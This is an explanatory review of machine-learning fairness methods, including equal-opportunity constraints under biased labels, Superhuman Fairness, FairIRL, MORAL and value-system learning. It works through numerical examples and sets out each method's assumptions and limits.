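Suppose 800 people from A and 200 from B apply for a job. Half of each group have strong résumés. Of the people with strong résumés, 80% are suitable for the job, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. The best rule is therefore to accept everyone with a strong résumé. But a prejudiced assessor has recorded half of the suitable applicants from B as unsuitable:

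| Applicants from B | Number | Suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong résumé | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Weak résumé | 100 | 20 | 10 |

In the records, most applicants from group B are marked unsuitable, even among those with strong résumés, so a program that minimises errors against the records will reject the whole group. The equal-opportunity constraint prevents this by requiring the program to accept the same share of each group's suitable applicants. However, the program can check that these shares are equal only against the biased records.

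| Rule | Errors according to the records | True errors | Share of recorded suitable applicants accepted, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong résumés from A only | 210 | 260 | 80% and 0% |
| Accept strong résumés from both groups | 230 | 200 | 80% and 80% |
| Reject everyone | 450 | 500 | 0% and 0% |

The first rule appears most accurate, but the constraint excludes it. The program then chooses the second, which makes 60 fewer true errors. The second rule appears less accurate only because of the assessor's prejudice, so fairness and accuracy don't conflict here.

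Let r be the share of applicants who belong to B, η the share of people about whom even the best rule is wrong, and ν the share of suitable applicants from B whom the assessor records as unsuitable. For this kind of bias, Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint leads to the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

The left-hand side is the number of additional recorded errors the program would make if it rejected everyone instead of using the best rule, divided by the number of applicants with a strong résumé. In the example it is 0.44. If B made up 80% of the applicants instead of 20%, it would be −0.04, because the best rule would produce 320 recorded errors and rejecting everyone would produce 300. The program would then reject everyone. The result depends on the size of the groups, as it does at the crosswalk.

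The full theorem also covers missing records, such as those of suitable people from B who never applied. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one-third, the constraint works as long as neither bias is total.

Equalized odds would exclude the best rule, because it also requires the program to accept the same share of applicants recorded as unsuitable from each group. The best rule accepts 20% of these applicants from A and 40% from B, since many of those from B are actually suitable.

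Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, can fail when records are missing. If half the suitable people from B are missing from the data, the best rule may accept half of A but only a third of B. Blum and Stangl also describe demographic parity as inadequate for mislabelled records, but it would work in the example, where half of each group has a strong résumé.

Another repair is to give triple weight to each person from B whom the assessor recorded as suitable, so that the share of suitable people in B matches the share in A. The strong résumés from B then count as 120 suitable and 60 unsuitable, and the program accepts them. This fails if many unsuitable people from B are also missing and the two distortions cancel out. The overall share of suitable people then looks normal, so the developer sees nothing to correct.

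All these results depend on the strong assumptions that both groups contain the same share of suitable people, that résumés are equally informative about both, and that the assessor's prejudice is unrelated to the strength of the résumé. The audit in Boston and Chicago casts doubt on the last assumption, since a better résumé helped applicants with White names much more than those with Black names. Suppose the assessor misjudges 60 of the 80 suitable people from B with strong résumés and none of the 20 with weak ones. The best rule then accepts 20 of the 40 people from B recorded as suitable, or 50%, compared with 80% for A, so the equal-opportunity constraint would exclude it.

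Blum and Stangl prove their results but do not test them on data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses one of those results as a case study for a testing method in which researchers start with data they treat as correct, add a known bias and check whether an algorithm can undo it. A developer could use this method to measure how badly the constraint fails when an assumption is slightly wrong.

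### Beating the demonstrators on several measures

Developers may not know which measure of fairness to impose. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, avoid choosing one by training a machine to do better than human decision makers on several measures at once. They assume that the decision makers mean well but make errors.

In this method, a demonstration is a whole batch of decisions, such as one official's predictions about several thousand people. The algorithm scores each batch on its error rate and on three gaps between groups. Two of these are the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds. The third is the gap in predictive rate parity, which compares how often the people accepted from each group turn out to be qualified, and does the same for those rejected. For each measure, the machine receives the penalty

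max(0, α(f(machine) − f(demonstrator)) + 1).

Here f is the error rate or the size of the gap, and α determines how much better than the demonstrator the machine must be to avoid a penalty. If α is 50, the margin is 2 percentage points. Against a demonstrator with an error rate of 22%, the machine receives a penalty of 0.5 if its rate is 21%, and none if it is 20% or lower. The algorithm draws decisions from the current model, adds up the penalties across all measures and demonstrations, and changes the model to make low-penalty decisions more likely. It also adjusts each α during training.

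The team used two standard datasets. One contains census records of 45,222 people, grouped by gender, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The other contains records of 6,172 criminal defendants, grouped by race, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The demonstrators were existing fairness algorithms rather than people. For each dataset, the team produced 50 batches of decisions from clean data and another 50 after randomly flipping 20% of the outcomes and group labels.

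The table shows how many of the demonstrations each method matched or beat on all four measures.

| Method | Income, clean | Income, noisy | Reoffending, clean | Reoffending, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Fairness | 94–96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rival that balances three fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Adjustment for demographic parity only | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |

(The paper's two figures for the first result differ slightly.) The new method did best or tied for best in every column. However, the score is relative to the demonstrators, and noise makes them easier to beat. On the income data, the score of the simple adjustment for demographic parity rose from 16% to 86%, even though its results got worse on all four measures. Its gap in demographic parity grew from 3.1 to 6.4 percentage points. The new method held up better, as its error rate fell from 21.1%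 to 20.3% and its parity gap grew only from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

Random noise is also very different from prejudice. If every demonstrator accepts people from group A 20 percentage points more often than people from group B, a machine with a 17-point gap could be fairer than all of them and still discriminate heavily. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be fair enough if the demonstrators are not well-intentioned.

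The method also needs the correct outcomes to calculate three of its four measures, and ratings from prejudiced supervisors would not be good enough.

### Learning a fairness standard from experts

In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Blandin and Kash (2024) want to apply a standard learned in one setting to another. They give the example of a university admissions board known for its fair decisions. A reward function that captured how the board weighed fairness against accuracy could guide decisions elsewhere.

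The FairIRL algorithm describes the expert's decisions with twelve numbers, including accuracy, three measures of equality and several rates for each group, such as the share of people accepted. It starts with a random classifier, a program that sorts people into two categories, and calculates the same twelve numbers for it. It looks for the weights that best separate the expert's numbers from the classifier's. If the expert's decisions are much more equal, for instance, equality receives a large weight. The algorithm then finds the classifier that does best under these weights, adds it to the classifiers being compared with the expert, and repeats the process until the latest classifier's numbers nearly match the expert's.

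Blandin and Kash require each classifier to treat people with the same characteristics alike, whatever later happened to them. This helps separate mistakes from preferences. An admissions board, for example, doesn't know who will graduate, but the researchers' data include the outcome. If the algorithm could use this outcome, it could build a perfect classifier, and every wrong decision by the board would look intentional.

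The tests again used algorithms as the experts, and each of the four was designed to meet a different fairness goal. The researchers first tested whether FairIRL could reproduce the experts' standards on new records from the same income dataset. Its classifiers matched three experts more closely than classifiers trained to copy the experts' decisions did. For the fourth, which limited prediction errors in each group, copying was slightly better.

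In the second test, FairIRL learned a standard from decisions about people in Massachusetts and applied it to Mississippi, where incomes are lower. It generally matched experts trained directly on Mississippi data more closely than copying did, especially when the expert put fairness ahead of accuracy. FairIRL cannot directly represent the two measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction, and it did less well on them.

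The third test applied weights from the income data to housing prices in Boston. The results resembled those of experts trained on the housing data, although FairIRL had no expert decisions about housing to learn from. But the groups in this dataset were districts with a larger or smaller share of Black residents, so the test provides little evidence about fairness between individuals.

As Blandin and Kash note, FairIRL may also learn a biased expert's bias. This can happen easily because the twelve numbers include a separate acceptance rate for each group. If a board favours applicants from A, the algorithm can give a positive weight to accepting people from A and a negative weight to accepting people from B. It would then carry the prejudice into new settings, which ordinary copying might not do. The method is therefore useful for spreading a good standard, but it can't determine whether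 a standard is good. As in other uses of IRL, the weights also can't be fully identified from the demonstrations.

### Combining demonstrators who disagree

If demonstrators follow different norms, a developer may want to keep the norms apart and ask someone how to balance them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this in two steps. The algorithm first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function from each demonstrator. It then trains a machine on a weighted sum of these rewards while a person compares pairs of the machine's attempts. Each comparison changes the weights, and the algorithm picks the pairs that should be most informative.

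Suppose one demonstrator cares about helping people and another about cleaning, and each act earns 1 point. The algorithm initially assigns equal probability to weights of 0.8 for helping and 0.2 for cleaning, and to the reverse. It shows someone two attempts. In the first, the robot helps three people and cleans one tile. In the second, it helps one person and cleans three tiles. If helping has the larger weight, the attempts are worth 2.6 and 1.4 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 77% chance that the person prefers the first. If the person prefers it, the probability that helping has the larger weight rises from 50% to 77%. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 92%.

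Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simple simulated worlds, with simulated demonstrators and simulated answers to its comparison questions. In the first, a robot could rescue six lost people or stand at a fire extinguisher, and the answers put rescuing people first. After 25 comparisons, the robot rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of 75 time steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 comparisons, a method that learned only from comparisons rescued 5.6 people but spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire, so the difference does not come only from better questions.

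In the second world, a robot could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, but both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then supplied hostile answers that always favoured the attempt with more broken vases. The robot still broke fewer vases as training continued, because the rewards inferred from both demonstrators discouraged breaking them and the weights on those rewards could not be negative.

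Peschl and colleagues point out that this protection requires every demonstrator to behave safely. The same mathematics would also preserve a prejudice that all the demonstrators share. If the inferred rewards for yielding to someone from B are −0.41 for one driver and −0.20 for another, every weighted average of the two is negative, so no answers could teach the car to yield. If a third driver has a reward of 0.41, the person answering can fix the problem by giving that driver enough weight. The developer therefore needs at least one fair demonstrator and a fair person to answer the questions.

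The answers also need to be reasonably consistent. When the researchers replaced 10% of the simulated answers with random ones, the robot's behaviour deviated much more from the intended balance. Replacing a larger share increased the deviation comparatively little.

### Learning separate values

MORAL assigns one reward to each demonstrator, whereas *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes one for each human value, such as comfort or sustainability. The algorithm learns each reward from experts, who compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves that value. It then infers from a particular person's behavior how much weight that person gives each value.

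For example, a drive through the city centre might score −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, so they take the motorway even though it is slower.

The tests of the first step used simulated preferences. In a model of Shanghai's road network with 714 road segments, the algorithm recovered the rewards for efficiency, comfort and sustainability almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons per value. The task was fairly easy because the input already contained travel time, fuel use and a measure of comfort. In a firefighting simulation, the rewards for following professional practice and for saving lives depended on the situation, and the estimates were less accurate.

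The method assumes that people agree on what each value means and that nobody wants to work against a value. At the crosswalk, these assumptions could filter out prejudice. Suppose the only values are speed and courtesy, and the experts agree that stopping is equally courteous whoever is waiting. Then no combination of weights can describe a driver who prefers A to B. The algorithm would describe the drivers as moderately courteous to everyone, which is inaccurate but probably more useful. But if the experts consider it more courteous to stop for someone from A, the prejudice becomes part of the meaning of courtesy and affects every driver's reward.

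A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), addresses local norms more directly by dividing a society into clusters of people who weigh the values similarly. Everyone shares the same definitions of the values, but each cluster gets its own weights and its own policy. The method looks for clusters that predict their members' choices well and differ clearly from one another. With a separate cluster for every driver, it could predict each one's choices perfectly, but many clusters would be nearly identical.

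This would suit a country where people in one region accept slower driving in exchange for more courtesy. But the clusters depend on what people prefer, whatever their reasons. If the definitions of the values left room for prejudice, prejudiced drivers could form a cluster and get a car that served their preferences. That would at least stop their habits from influencing everybody else's car, and the developer could decline to offer that cluster's policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulated environments.

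### Penalising bias as a robot learns

These methods all rely on demonstrations or comparisons to define good behaviour. *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a method that monitors a robot while it learns and reduces its reward when its behaviour looks biased.

Their robot waits on customers in a simulated restaurant. The system counts how often it ignores a customer, answers late, stands at an awkward distance or comes dangerously close. For each problem, it compares one group of customers with all the others. If the robot ignores 10% of Black customers and 4% of the rest, the score for that problem and group is 0.06. The system averages the scores across groups and passes them to a detector trained to recognise behaviour that people consider biased. The robot's reward is

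(1 − ignoring) + (1 − lateness) + (1 − awkward distance) + (1 − danger),

where each word stands for the average score on that problem. If the detector finds bias, the system halves the reward. A robot with four scores of 0.1 would therefore earn 3.6 normally and 1.8 if detected.

According to the paper's abstract, 24 people helped generate 1,000 demonstrations, but according to its evaluation section, the researchers simulated the 1,000 records and the volunteers judged the robot's behaviour. The detector was 98% accurate when measured against a threshold the researchers had set by hand, so this figure doesn't show that other people would agree with the detector. The simulated records covered bias by race, age and disability, but not gender.

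Zhu and colleagues tested the detector with two standard learning algorithms. It reduced the average bias score from 0.093 to 0.066 with PPO and from 0.104 to 0.082 with REINFORCE. But with REINFORCE, the score for dangerous closeness nearly doubled, from 0.079 to 0.147, an increase that can't be seen from the average alone. The researchers recommend treating danger as the most serious problem, yet they gave all four problems equal weight in the experiment.

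The reward formula has the same weakness as the equal-rates constraint at the crosswalk. It contains only differences between groups, so a robot that ignored every customer would receive the maximum reward of 4. The bias scores are also differences, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. A practical system would also need a reward for serving people well.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must supply | How researchers tested it | Can it adapt to local norms? |
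|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Group labels and sound data on one group | Mathematical proof | Only with separate training for each place |
| Superhuman Fairness | Group labels, correct outcomes and well-meaning demonstrators | Real records, simulated demonstrators | Only with separate training for each place |
| FairIRL | Group labels, correct outcomes and fair experts | Real records, algorithms as experts | It carries one standard to new places |
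| MORAL | Separate demonstrators, at least one of them fair, and a person to answer questions | Simulation | Yes, with different weights |
| Value-system learning | A list of values with agreed meanings, and people's comparisons | Simulation | Yes, with weights for each person or cluster |
| Restaurant robot | Group labels and human judgments of bias | Simulated robot, some human judgments | Only with a detector for each place |

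Four of the six methods need group labels during training, which a company may lack or may not be allowed to collect. A machine trained without labels can still detect groups. It may pick up gender from people's movements even where, according to Londoño and colleagues, a human observer couldn't. Without labels, the developer couldn't easily notice this.

A developer using methods that rely on group labels could also mistake a local custom for discrimination. Suppose most people from A live in a city where drivers stop for anyone near the kerb, and most people from B live in one where drivers stop only for people who have stepped into the road. If the developer forces the car to yield to both groups at the same overall rate, it may behave unexpectedly in both cities. It would be safer to compare how the car treats the two groups within each city.

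None of these tests trained a machine on the prejudiced decisions of real people and then checked whether the correction worked. The 2022 audit of large American employers would make such a test possible, because its designers assigned the names at random. Researchers could train a screening program on the employers' replies with and without each suitable correction. They would then measure how much of the 2.1-point gap remained and whether the program had narrowed the gap by contacting more Black applicants or fewer White ones.
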